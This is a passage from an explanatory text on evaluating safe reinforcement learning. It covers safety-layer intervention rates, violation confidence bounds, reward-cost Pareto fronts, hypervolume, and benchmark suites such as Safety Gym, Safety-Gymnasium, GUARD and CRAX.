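Here uⱼ is the filter's planned action, π(xⱼ) is the action the agent would propose in the predicted state xⱼ, and w(j) is a weight. Setting M = 1 gives the standard filter. With a larger M, the filter intervenes earlier, so it could have a higher intervention rate but make gentler corrections.

The way a safety layer corrects an action affects how often it has to intervene later. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projecting an action onto the edge of the certified set often leaves a small certified set at the next step, which makes another intervention more likely. In their experiments, a lower intervention rate often went with a higher reward, but not always. When they trained a simulated quadrotor with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm, and continuous actions, random replacement altered 23 percent of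 actions and earned a reward of −0.39, while projection altered 47 percent and earned −0.31. Rewards varied enough between runs that this difference may be chance, but halving the number of interventions didn't guarantee a better result.

### One axis with two units

Krasowski and colleagues plot intervention rates for replacement, projection and masking on the same axis. For replacement and projection, the rate is the share of steps on which the layer altered the action. This definition doesn't work for masking, because a discrete mask would always have a rate of 0, while their continuous mask, when active, alters almost every action. For masking they compare volumes instead:

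average volume of A_cert over the episode / volume of A_cert at equilibrium

At equilibrium, the pendulum or quadrotor rests at its target. The ratio, as printed, rises when the mask becomes less restrictive. If the certified set were always as large as it is at equilibrium, the "intervention rate" would be 1, whereas a replacement layer that never intervenes has a rate of 0.

The published results suggest that the plots show something closer to one minus this ratio. On the pendulum, masked agents have a rate of 0.00 and earn about as much as the best of the others. Under the printed formula, that rate would mean their certified sets were almost empty throughout, which is hard to reconcile with good performance. The rate makes sense as one minus the ratio, because a well-balanced pendulum spends most of its time near equilibrium.

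Even with that correction, the curves have different units. A rate of 30 percent for replacement means that the layer changed three actions in ten. For masking, it means that the volume of the certified set was on average 30 percent smaller than at equilibrium. Losing those actions doesn't affect performance if the agent had no use for them, but could reduce it a lot if the best action was among them. The volume also depends on the number of action components, so halving the range of both of the quadrotor's inputs removes 75 percent of it. Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement intervenes less than both projection and masking, but only the comparison with projection is like for like.

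When actions are discrete, masking and replacement layers can be compared by the probability that the policy gives to uncertified actions before the layer acts. In the pedal example, the policy gave the certified actions a total probability of 0.20 before masking, so a replacement layer would have intervened with probability 0.80. Researchers could record this probability for masked agents too, but it would probably make masking look worse than it is, because a masked agent has no incentive to learn lower probabilities for actions it can never take.

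### When success and intervention diverge

The parked car would fail on success rate, but that measure depends on how the researchers define success. It also treats an agent that barely reaches the goal in time the same as one that gets there quickly. Time to completion is meant to capture this difference, but it normally covers only successful episodes. An agent that finishes nine episodes out of ten in an average of 20 seconds can therefore look worse than one that finishes only the five easiest, in an average of 12 seconds. Counting each failure at the full time limit avoids this, although the result then depends on the limit. Some tasks fix the completion time. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in exactly five seconds, so only its accuracy could vary.

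*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) reports both success and intervention for simulated legged robots. When a robot leaves a hand-set region around its upright posture, a separate recovery controller takes over to bring it back. The researchers trained this controller by reinforcement learning. It has no certificate, so an intervention may fail. They trained each method ten times on each of three robots: HalfCheetah, which runs in a plane, and the four-legged Ant and Go1.

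On the Go1 robot, the agent reached the success threshold in all ten runs and earned the highest reward of the methods compared. The recovery controller was still active on about 5 percent of steps at the end of training. This persistent intervention rate accompanied success because the agent earned more reward with the controller available than with it switched off.

In the Ant results, by contrast, the controller intervenes but the robot doesn't learn the task. The Ant's recovery controller was weaker, and in the SafeExplorer runs 8.7 percent of interventions ended in a fall, over 40 times the HalfCheetah rate. Two other methods with the same controller averaged more than 50,000 training falls and never reached the success threshold. According to Daneshmand and colleagues, these agents never learned to avoid dangerous states where the recovery failed, and kept returning to them. An intervention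 rate includes both successful and failed rescues, so for uncertified layers the share of interventions that fail matters as much as the rate.

Their main measure combines safety and success by counting the falls in training before an agent's average reward first stays above a threshold for a set period. On HalfCheetah, at a threshold of 2,400, PPO-Lagrangian, which penalises falls instead of using a recovery controller, succeeded in all ten runs after about one fall on average. SafeExplorer succeeded in nine, after about eight falls. But at thresholds of 2,850 and above, no method had both a higher success rate and fewer falls than SafeExplorer. The average number of falls covers only runs that reach the threshold, so the researchers also report how many runs succeeded. Without that number, a method could look very safe because of one lucky run out of ten.

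The paper also separates two rates that are easy to confuse. The recovery rate is the share of steps outside the safe region when the controller takes over there. The out-of-region rate, β, is the share when the agent acts alone. Researchers can observe only the first during training, because the agent never acts alone outside the region. But the second is the one that limits how much the return can change if they remove the controller:

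difference in return ≤ 2r_max · β / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. Returns with and without the controller differ by at most 2r_max/(1 − γ), so the bound is useful only if β is below 1 − γ, which is 1 percent for γ = 0.99. An observed intervention rate of 5 percent therefore gives no reliable estimate of how the agent would perform without the controller.

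### Chattering and the input-change norm

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues introduced the input-change norm because earlier work had described chattering only in words. They compute it by summing the squared rates of change of the executed action and taking the square root. The norm grows with the length of the flight, and a given jump in the input counts twice as much if the time step is halved.

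The norm doesn't distinguish oscillation from a single jolt. If the car's acceleration drops once by 6 metres per second squared, the sum of squared changes is 36. If the acceleration chatters instead, alternately rising and falling by 1 over 36 steps, the sum is also 36. On a small Crazyflie drone, the researchers also measured the oscillation itself. Near the boundary, the drone swung through 16.3 centimetres on average with the standard filter and 3.6 with the version that plans corrections ten steps ahead.

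A high norm may come from the agent rather than the filter, since some tasks need rapid changes of input. An earlier filter for miniature racing cars penalised every change of input, which smooths the motion but also alters safe commands. Such a filter could lower the norm, and so score well on chattering, while preventing a quick, safe manoeuvre.

Smoothness and return don't always improve together. In the training study, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for each correction. The heaviest penalty gave the smoothest control, with a norm of 3.0 and a return of 202.4 out of a possible 250. A penalty one hundredth as large gave the highest return, 214.1, with a norm of 7.5. On the real drone, the agent with the highest return had a norm of 199.9, but this can't be compared directly with the simulated norms because the inputs were rotor thrusts in simulation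 and target angles on the real drone.

### When the filter finds no feasible action

A predictive filter can fail to find any plan that satisfies its constraints. In theory, this never happens if the filter finds such a plan at the first step, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues prove for their multi-step filter. That first plan has H actions and ends in the terminal set under any allowed disturbance. After the first action, H − 1 remain. The filter can add one action from the terminal controller, which keeps the system in the terminal set, to complete the plan again. The same argument applies at every later step.

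A nonzero infeasible share therefore means that one of the proof's assumptions or the software has failed. The model error may have exceeded its bound, or the solver may have run into numerical trouble. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors made the optimisation infeasible when they used projection. An infeasible step counts the same whether the last good plan still works or the step leads to a crash.

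An infeasible share of zero isn't always reassuring either. In the training study, the filter had soft constraints, which its plan could violate for a penalty. The optimisation therefore had a solution at every step, and the infeasible share was zero by construction. The failures appeared in the violation count instead. Violations remained on about 0.22 percent of training steps, and the researchers attribute them to the soft constraints.

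### What zero violations proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent episodes without a violation, and p is the unknown probability of a violation in one episode. The chance of n clean episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent episodes without a violation, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its violation probability per episode is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 episodes without a violation, the probability could still be 1 percent, and an agent with that probability has a 63 percent chance of at least one violation in its next 100 episodes.

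Krasowski and colleagues tested a PPO agent with discrete actions and no safety layer on the quadrotor for 30 episodes and report a violation rate of 0.00. Even if there were no violations at all, the upper bound on the true violation rate is still about 10 percent, so the result is weak evidence that an agent can do without a safety layer.

The bound requires independent episodes, so researchers can't make it smaller by counting steps instead. A hundred flights of 250 steps contain 25,000 steps, but successive steps are nearly the same situation, so the right bound is 3 percent per flight, not 3/25,000 per step. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If all the flights use one trained agent, it covers that agent, not the training method.

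If a certificate's assumptions hold, the probability of a violation is exactly zero, for any agent and any number of episodes. Testing cannot establish this, because the 3/n bound never reaches zero. But the assumptions can fail. For the real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a largest model error of 0.1267. Because there were many outliers, they gave the filter a bound of 0.0515, the mean error plus three standard deviations. The guarantee therefore did not cover the largest errors they had already measured.

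Test flights check assumptions like this one. A single violation shows that the model, the bound or the software is wrong, while n clean flights are still consistent with a failure probability of up to about 3/n. But how much a clean flight reveals about the filter depends on the agent. A parked agent can complete 3,000 episodes without a violation and without triggering the filter. Those episodes bound that agent's failure probability at about 0.1 percent, but they don't test the filter's interventions.

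## How is a trade-off curve of reward against cost drawn and read?

Neither return nor cost alone is enough to judge a policy, as the parked car shows, so researchers often plot them together. Each policy is a point, with its average cost per episode on the horizontal axis and its average return on the vertical axis. The best policies are towards the top left. Some papers swap the axes. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), for example, plots return on the horizontal axis, so the best policies are towards the bottom right.

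One policy dominates another if it has at least as much return and at most as much cost, and does strictly better on one of the two. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Take three policies for a robot whose cost counts unsafe steps:

| Policy | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 4 |
| Middling | 10 | 5 |
| Bold | 25 | 12 |

All three policies are on the front, because each gain in return comes with a higher cost. A fourth policy with a cost of 12 and a return of 4.5 would not be on it, because the middling policy has a lower cost and a higher return.

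### Sweeping a penalty weight

The simplest way to trace a front is to subtract a penalty for cost and train an agent for each of several weights λ:

score = return − λ · cost

At penalty weight λ, the cautious policy scores 4, the middling one 5 − 10λ and the bold one 12 − 25λ. The middling policy beats the cautious one only if λ is below 0.1, and it beats the bold one only if λ is above 7/15, or about 0.47. No λ meets both conditions, so the middling policy never scores highest. As λ rises, the highest-scoring policy changes from bold to cautious at 0.32, where both score 4 and the middling policy scores 1.8. On the plot, the middling point lies below the straight line between the other two, and no fixed penalty can select such a point.

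Weighted rankings have the same limitation. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark suite of operations research problems, first identifies the algorithms on the front and then ranks them by a weighted combination of reward and violation. An algorithm in the middling position would pass the first stage but would not rank first in the second under any weighting.

Trained agents can behave worse than this arithmetic suggests. SafeLife is a grid world with living patterns of cells, and an agent causes side effects when it disrupts patterns it should have left alone. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained with a range of side-effect penalties. When the task was to remove patterns, the exact penalty weight hardly mattered as long as it was small. Performance dropped quickly above a weight of about 0.35, but side effects fell to near zero only at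 higher weights. Agents trained with weights between these two points did worse on both performance and side effects.

A perfect optimiser could not produce those in-between agents, because a policy that dominates another also has the higher score at every positive λ. The dip therefore comes from imperfect learning and isn't evidence of which trade-offs the task allows. In a harder task, where agents had to create patterns, every agent in the sweep had a lower combined score than an agent that did nothing. This inactive agent is worth plotting on any front because it needs no training.

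### Sweeping a cost budget

Alternatively, the researcher can fix a budget d, look for the policy with the highest return among those with an average cost of at most d, and repeat this for other budgets. If the robot has to choose one of the three policies, it will choose the middle one when the budget is at least 10 but less than 25, whereas no penalty would lead it to that policy.

The robot could also toss a weighted coin before each episode, following the bold policy with probability 0.4 and the cautious one with probability 0.6. Then:

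average cost = 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 0 = 10

average return = 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.2

The mixture dominates the middling policy because it has the same average cost and 2.2 more return. If mixtures are allowed, the middling policy is no longer on the front, and the best return for a cost budget d is 4 + 0.32d, up to d = 25.

But suppose the cost of each of the three policies doesn't vary between episodes. The middling policy then never costs more than 10, while the mixture costs 25 in 40 percent of episodes. Anyone who cares about the worst episode would prefer the middling policy, even though it is dominated. A hard guarantee rules out both and leaves only the cautious policy.

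Budget sweeps can also fail in practice. Lagrangian methods enforce a budget by raising λ when the cost is above it and lowering λ when the cost is below it. With a budget of 10, such a method could hover around λ = 0.32 and flip between the cautious and bold policies without settling near a cost of 10. *Seeing Before Colliding* reports results for a Lagrangian version of PPO trained on a simulated racing task with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The return was about 63.8 each time, and the cost stayed between 40.7 and 46.5. The three budgets produced practically the same point, and all three runs were over budget, so a plot should show the measured cost rather than the requested budget.

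A front can also make policies look better than they are. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) draws its fronts from 200 trained policies per method. With that many, some will be on the front because their test episodes happened to go well. Retesting those policies on new episodes would remove this bias.

### What happens at a budget of zero

For a certified layer, the zero-cost end of the front is the relevant one, and learning algorithms without such a layer often do badly there. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen to a target orientation. Dropping the pen incurs a cost of 1 and can happen only once per episode. As they lowered the cost budget for CPO, the agent failed less often but became more conservative, until at 0.01 the hand did not move. At a budget of zero, the agent rarely failed but learned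 nothing about the task. They therefore used a budget of 0.1 in their main experiments, which allows the hand to drop the pen in about one episode in ten.

When a safe agent earns little reward, much of the loss may come from poor learning rather than from the safety requirement itself. In a small grid world called Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. An ordinary agent learned to move back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When Mani and colleagues let the agent also observe its distance to the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal, which shows that the task already had a safe route. They attribute the first agent's failure to heavy penalties early in training, which led it to overestimate the risk everywhere.

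With the robot hand, giving CPO a learned estimate of how many steps away a failure was raised the return from 4,154 to 7,176 at the same budget of 0.1, and reduced the number of failures during training from 6,667 to 4,797. The returns varied a lot between the five runs, but plain CPO was evidently some way below the best attainable front. The paper's trade-off plots show the total cost during training on the horizontal axis, not the cost of the finished policy.

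Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the budget to zero for ten existing algorithms and compared them with their own on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. In place of average cost they use the safety probability, which is the share of episodes without a violation. In place of return they use "safe reward", which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero:

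safe reward = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ · 1[Cᵢ = 0]

Here Rᵢ and Cᵢ are the return and cost of episode i, and N is the number of episodes. Their results table prints dominated pairs in grey. These are seven of the eleven methods on one task, Point Goal, in which a robot has to reach a target without touching hazards:

| Method | Safe reward | Safety probability | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 2.2 | 0.34 | No |
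| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 0.68 | No |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 | 0.47 | Yes, by SB-TRPO |
| CUP | 0.95 | 0.15 | Yes, by SB-TRPO |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 0.79 | No |
| CPO | −1.3 | 0.86 | No |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 | 0.88 | No |

Being on the front is weak evidence that a method is good. The robot earns reward for approaching the target and loses it for moving away, so a robot that never moved would earn 0. If it started clear of hazards, its safety probability would be 1, and it would dominate both CPO and C-TRPO.

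Safe reward also improves after a violation if the agent's return is negative. On this task, CPO's ordinary return was −1.5, but its safe reward was −1.3. Wagner and colleagues limit this problem by highlighting a best value only among methods with a positive safe reward and a safety probability of at least 50 percent.

With a cost budget of zero, SB-TRPO still averaged a cost of 18 per episode on Point Goal. Since 68 percent of its episodes had zero cost, the others must have averaged about 56, a split much like the coin toss between a cautious policy and a bold one. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and the researchers recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

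They also relaxed the budget to 15 for four of the existing algorithms and concluded that this made the algorithms much less safe without a matching gain in reward. On the Car Circle task, that is true of TRPO-Lagrangian. Its result under the looser budget was dominated by its earlier one, as its safe reward fell from 11 to 6.8 and its safety probability fell from 0.81 to 0.44. CPO's safe reward, however, rose from 0.96 to 8.3 as its safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.54.

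Instead of a budget, SB-TRPO has a "safety bias" β, and each update must achieve at least a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available in one step. Varying β from 0.6 to 0.9 traced a nearly straight front between reward and safety probability, and the other methods were mostly below it. However, each of those methods has only one point on the plot, at its default settings, so some of them might have better trade-offs at other settings.

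The theory behind SB-TRPO predicts no such front. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for finite problems and exact updates, every β strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the lowest possible cost and the highest return available at that cost. The spread they observed must therefore come from finite training and approximate updates, and it can be large. In a version of SB-TRPO with a learned critic, raising β from 0.75 to 0.80 cut the safe reward on Car Goal from 5.9 to 2.3 and raised the safety probability from 0.40 to 0.62.

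### Sweeping the layer's own caution setting

A safety layer has its own settings, such as the decay rate of a barrier, the width of a safety margin or the failure probability that a shield allows. Varying one of these across a range shows more directly how much reward the agent loses as the layer becomes stricter.

Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, give such a sweep in numbers. Their planner moves a seven-jointed robot arm past a fixed obstacle, and a barrier function B corrects each step of the plan. The condition is:

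B(next) ≥ (1 − α) · B(now)

At α = 0 the arm may not give up any of its safety margin, while at α = 1 it may use up the whole margin in one step. They tested each setting on 500 scenarios:

| α | Steps corrected | Goal reached | No collision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 56.4% | 88.2% | 46.8% |
| 0.05 | 67.0% | 86.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% |
| 0.10 | 52.3% | 88.2% | 85.0% | 74.4% |
| 0.20 | 37.9% | 91.4% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
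| 0.25 | 34.1% | 92.2% | 79.2% | 74.0% |
| 0.30 | 31.7% | 92.2% | 75.8% | 71.0% |
| 1.00 | 19.7% | 99.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% |

Raising the slack from 0 to 0.05 lets the arm reach its goal in an additional 29.8 percent of the scenarios, while collisions rise by only 1.2 percentage points. Raising it from 0.30 to 1.00 increases the share of scenarios in which the arm reaches its goal by 6.8 points, but collisions rise by 17.4 points. The 0.30 setting is dominated by 0.25, at which the arm reaches the goal just as often with fewer collisions.

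The combined success rate is highest at a setting of 0.20, but with 500 scenarios its standard error is about 2 points, so the settings from 0.05 to 0.25 are hard to tell apart. Over the same range, the share of plans without a collision falls from 87.0 to 79.2 percent. The success rate does not show this decline because hitting the obstacle and failing to arrive count equally as failures.

This barrier is a neural network trained on examples, so it has no certificate, and the planner does not use reinforcement learning. With a valid barrier and an exact model, the arm would avoid collisions at every α from 0 to 1, and only the share of goals reached would vary.

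*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) varies the risk limit of a provably safe shield, meaning the highest probability of failure that the shield may allow over a whole run. In one test, a delivery drone followed a greedy policy that ignored safety and failed with probability 0.24. A shield that accepted no risk allowed 20.7 percent of the drone's actions. A shield built from earlier runs allowed 21.8 percent at a risk limit of 1 percent, 25.9 percent at 5 percent and 65.6 percent at 20 percent, and the drone's failure probability reached the limit each time. These figures form a trade-off curve, but they measure freedom of action rather than return. How much return the extra actions would bring depends on the task.

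The same work proves that a shield can be both safe and fully permissive when the risk limit is zero, but not in general when it is higher. Suppose the limit is 50 percent and a fair coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each offering an action that always ends in failure. A policy that takes this action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent tries to take the action in the left room, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the right one. It has to block some acceptable policies or allow the unacceptable one, so even an ideal shield may reduce the reward when the risk limit is above zero.

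Changing a shield's setting sometimes has no effect. The shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compare the safety of each action with that of the safest one available, and a parameter δ sets how close the two must be. In the drone tests and the other benchmarks of the 2026 work, the agent could avoid failure entirely, so the lowest risk was zero. Because δ works as a multiplier, no value of it let the agent take any risk.

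### Hypervolume

Researchers who want to compare whole fronts often reduce each one to a single number, the hypervolume. They choose a reference point with a high cost and a low return, and measure the area of the plot that the front dominates, up to that point. With a reference cost of 30 and a reference return of 0, the three policies cover:

30 × 4 + 20 × 1 + 5 × 7 = 175

The first term is the cautious policy's rectangle, and the other two are the strips that the middling and bold policies add above it. If one front dominates another, it has the larger hypervolume. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) describes hypervolume as the only common indicator with this property.

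When neither front dominates the other, the ranking can depend on the reference point. Suppose a rival method produces a single policy with a cost of 5 and a return of 6. With a reference cost of 30, it covers 25 × 6 = 150, which is less than the three policies cover. With a reference cost of 25, it covers 120 and the three policies cover 115. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar case in which a front leads 44 to 40 with one reference point and trails 48 to 49 with another.

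A policy beyond the reference point adds nothing to the score. In *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator controls* (2025), the standard TD3 algorithm scored zero on one problem for this reason, and the researchers chose new bounds to get a clearer comparison. One common rule is to set the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the front, but *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that weak algorithms can still fall outside it.

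A more basic problem for certified layers is that the choice of reference point determines how much extra return can make up for violations, which a hard guarantee is supposed to rule out regardless of return. The cautious policy alone covers an area of 4 times the reference cost. The rival, with a cost of 5 and a return of 6, covers a smaller area than the cautious policy if the reference cost is 12 (42 against 48), but a larger one if it is 30 (150 against 120).

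### The zero-violation edge

A hard guarantee amounts to a cost budget of zero, which is the left edge of the plot. If the front is exact, its height there is J_safe, the best return of any truly safe policy. In the three-policy example, J_safe is 4. If no policy can earn more than the bold one, the best return without the constraint, J_free, is 12, so the constraint lowers the best return by 8. The slope at the left edge is the return gained per unit of cost as the budget first rises above zero, which is 0.32 in the example if policies can be mixed.

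A certified layer's results all lie on the zero-cost edge of the plot as long as its assumptions hold. Making the layer more or less cautious only moves the point up or down that edge, and the highest point dominates the others. Extra caution therefore appears on the plot only as lost reward. A filter that assumes wet-road braking will usually score below one that assumes a dry road, even though only the first is still safe in the rain. To show the benefit of caution, a plot needs a different horizontal axis, such as the weakest brakes for which the guarantee holds.

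An uncertified agent that completes its test episodes without a violation also has zero cost, so its point looks the same as that of a filter with a proof of safety.

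## What do Safety Gym and its successors measure?

Point Goal, the task in Wagner and colleagues' table, belongs to a family of benchmark suites that began with Safety Gym in 2019. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a set of simulated robot tasks with separate signals for reward and cost. Earlier papers on safe learning used different environments and procedures, which made their methods hard to compare. Many later figures for return and cost come from Safety Gym or suites that build on it. Safety Gym's tasks suit agents that learn under a cost budget, but they are a poor fit for certified safety layers.

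### Robots, tasks and costs

Each Safety Gym task pairs one of three robots with one of three jobs. Point moves in a plane, with one motor for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with twelve joint controls. In Goal, the robot travels to a target; in Button, it presses whichever of several buttons lights up; and in Push, it pushes a box to a target. A new target appears after each success, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

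Each of the nine pairs has three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and is for debugging. Level 1 adds some things to avoid and level 2 adds many more, so the suite has 18 constrained tasks. The things to avoid are hazards (circles on the ground), fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons. The cost is the usual 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so touching two vases at once gives the same cost as touching one. The layout changes at random before every episode, so an agent cannot memorise one safe route.

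### How Safety Gym scores an agent

Ray and colleagues measured three things for each training run. These were the final average return J_r, the final average cost per episode J_c, and the cost rate ρ over the whole of training:

ρ = total cost during training / total number of training steps

With 1,000 steps per episode and a budget of 25, an agent whose average cost per training episode is within the budget has a cost rate of at most 0.025. Unlike the final cost, the cost rate includes the costs incurred throughout training. However, it doesn't distinguish steady costs from erratic ones. An agent that incurs a cost of 20 in every episode and one that alternates between 0 and 40 both have a rate of 0.02, but only the second exceeds the budget in any episode. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

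To compare two agents, they first check the budget. Any agent that exceeds it ranks below every agent that doesn't. If both are within the budget and have trained for the same number of steps, agent A dominates agent B when:

J_r(A) ≥ J_r(B) and ρ(A) ≤ ρ(B), with at least one of the two strict

A Pareto front of finished policies uses the final cost, whereas this rule uses the cost of training. The budget check is also so strict that, with a budget of 25, an agent with an excellent return and a final cost of 25.1 ranks below a robot that never moves and has no cost.

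Returns differ in scale between tasks, so Ray and colleagues divide each result by that of PPO trained without any constraint on the same task:

normalised return = J_r / J_r(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(ε, J_c(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

Here d is the budget, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose PPO has a return of 20 and a cost of 75, while a constrained agent has a return of 8 and a cost of 30. The agent's normalised return is 8/20, or 0.4. With a budget of 25, the agent exceeds the budget by 5 and PPO exceeds it by 50, so the agent's normalised violation is 5/50, or 0.1.

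### The results from 2019

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on the 18 constrained tasks, three times each. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps and Doggo agents for 100 million. PPO and TRPO, a related algorithm that limits the size of each policy update, ignored the cost. The other three had a budget of 25. These are the averages at the end of training:

| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
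|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the budget but earned 76 and 67 percent less return than PPO. CPO earned only 22 percent less, but it exceeded the budget by 59 percent as much as PPO did, which means that much of its return came from unsafe behaviour. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO's updates, and note that their finding contradicts the original CPO experiments, in which CPO did better than Lagrangian methods.

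The size of these losses depends on the baseline. On the six tasks with the Point robot, CPO's normalised return was 1.005, while TRPO, the algorithm that CPO extends, scored 1.436. CPO therefore lost nothing relative to PPO but 30 percent relative to TRPO. PPO's return on these tasks was evidently well below J_free.

The averages also combine very different tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.354 at level 1 and 0.126 at level 2. With Doggo it was 0.0, although unconstrained algorithms, including ordinary PPO, taught the same robot to walk and earn high returns. The Lagrangian methods could learn to avoid things with the Point robot, but the constrained algorithms struggled to learn walking and avoidance together. The zero is therefore more likely a failure of learning than a measure of how much return a robot must give up to walk safely.

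### Why these losses are not those of a safety layer

None of the five algorithms had a component that checked actions. The constrained ones learned to keep their average cost down, and a cost limit of 25 allowed unsafe contact in 2.5 percent of time steps. This affects all three gaps between the best unconstrained return and a trained agent's return.

The constraint itself reduces these agents' return less than it would reduce a filtered agent's. Every policy that is always safe has a cost of zero and therefore satisfies a budget of 25, so the best return within the budget is at least J_safe. There is also no price of caution, because there is no verifier that could reject a safe action. The learning loss, however, may well be larger. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms without a memory of past experience have to keep running into unsafe events to learn about them. A filter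 with a good model can identify what is unsafe from the start.

Two of these differences favour the soft-constraint agent, one favours the filtered agent, and nobody has measured their net effect. A normalised return of 0.24 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the return a robot with a certified layer would get in the same task.

### Safety-Gymnasium and the speed limit

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the most widely used successor. It replaced an interface to the physics simulator that was no longer supported, and adjusted the Point and Car robots because they tended to oscillate. It also added a racing car, a four-legged ant, tasks with camera images, tasks for several agents, and a library of 16 algorithms.

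They also changed the cost score. They divide an agent's whole cost by the budget, so any value up to 1 complies, whereas Safety Gym compares the agent's excess cost with PPO's. The agent with a cost of 30 in the earlier example has a normalised violation of 0.1 in Safety Gym and a normalised cost of 1.2 in Safety-Gymnasium.

The new Velocity tasks reward a robot for running fast but impose a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. On the six single-agent versions, PPO-Lagrangian reduced PPO's cost by 98 percent and its return by 45 percent. With the ant, seven of the eight constrained algorithms achieved between 51 and 55 percent of PPO's return. Because such different algorithms had such similar returns, the speed limit itself probably removes about half the return, and a better algorithm probably could not recover it while obeying the limit.

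OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, an undated results page from another software library, gives raw scores that support this. On the ant task, TRPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 3,042 at a cost of 19.5, while a version of TRPO that trains with episodes cut short for safety earned 3,053 at a cost of 0.4, so using most of the budget of 25 brought no extra return. On the same task with a humanoid robot, the equivalent version of PPO earned 6,321 at a cost of 0.00, compared with returns of 6,624 for PPO-Lagrangian and 9,116 for plain PPO. These agents are not certified, but their scores show that keeping cost near zero can sacrifice about as much return as keeping it within a budget of 25 when the only unsafe behavior is moving too fast.

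The loss in return varies more across navigation tasks. On level 1 of Point Goal, OmniSafe lists returns of 27.2 for TRPO and 18.5 for TRPO-Lagrangian, a loss of 32 percent. On level 2, where the hazards are denser, the returns are 25.6 and 4.6, a loss of 82 percent. In Ji and colleagues' own results, a constrained algorithm earned 5.3 times PPO's return on a Push task while staying within the budget, so PPO must have learned that task badly.

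### GUARD and safe-control-gym

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a second suite from the same year, extends Safety Gym with robot arms, a drone and several walking robots, as well as tasks in which the robot chases moving targets or keeps them out of a protected area. It also adds "ghosts", dangerous areas that move slowly towards the robot. All the algorithms in its comparison build on TRPO and use the same network size, so differences between them come from how they handle safety rather than from the underlying learner.

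GUARD sets the target cost to zero, which is closer to a hard guarantee than a budget of 25. The constrained algorithms rarely achieved it. Two of the methods correct individual actions, as a filter does. One, Safety Layer, projects each action onto the set that a learned linear model predicts to be safe, and the other adjusts the action using a learned estimate of future cost. Neither provides a proof of safety, and both must run unconstrained for the first third of training to collect the data they learn from.

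Safety Layer worked well with the drone and a three-jointed arm, but costs rose considerably with the ant, whose motion a linear model describes poorly. Zhao and colleagues say the two action-correcting methods reduced cost more than the other approaches across the benchmark as a whole, but rank them last for safety in a closer look at four selected test suites.

Their normalised reward has a ceiling:

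normalised reward = min(reward / reward of TRPO, 1)

An agent that earned 5.3 times the baseline would score 1. This cap keeps one odd result from dominating an average, but it also hides any case where a constrained agent beats an unconstrained one.

The safe-control-gym suite (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2022) is smaller and simpler. It contains a cart that balances a pole and a quadrotor that moves in one or two dimensions. Users can specify constraints and add disturbances to the robot's inputs, its state and its inertial properties, such as mass. They can therefore test whether a controller stays safe when the real system differs from the expected one, which Safety Gym was not designed to do. The suite's very simple dynamics are an advantage for someone who has to prove that an action is safe, though Zhao and colleagues regard them as a limitation.

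### CRAX and its baselines

The newest of these suites, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026), moved the simulation onto graphics processors. On three tasks found in both suites, it reached 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues could therefore train every agent for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as Safety Gym's Point and Car agents had, and repeat each run ten times.

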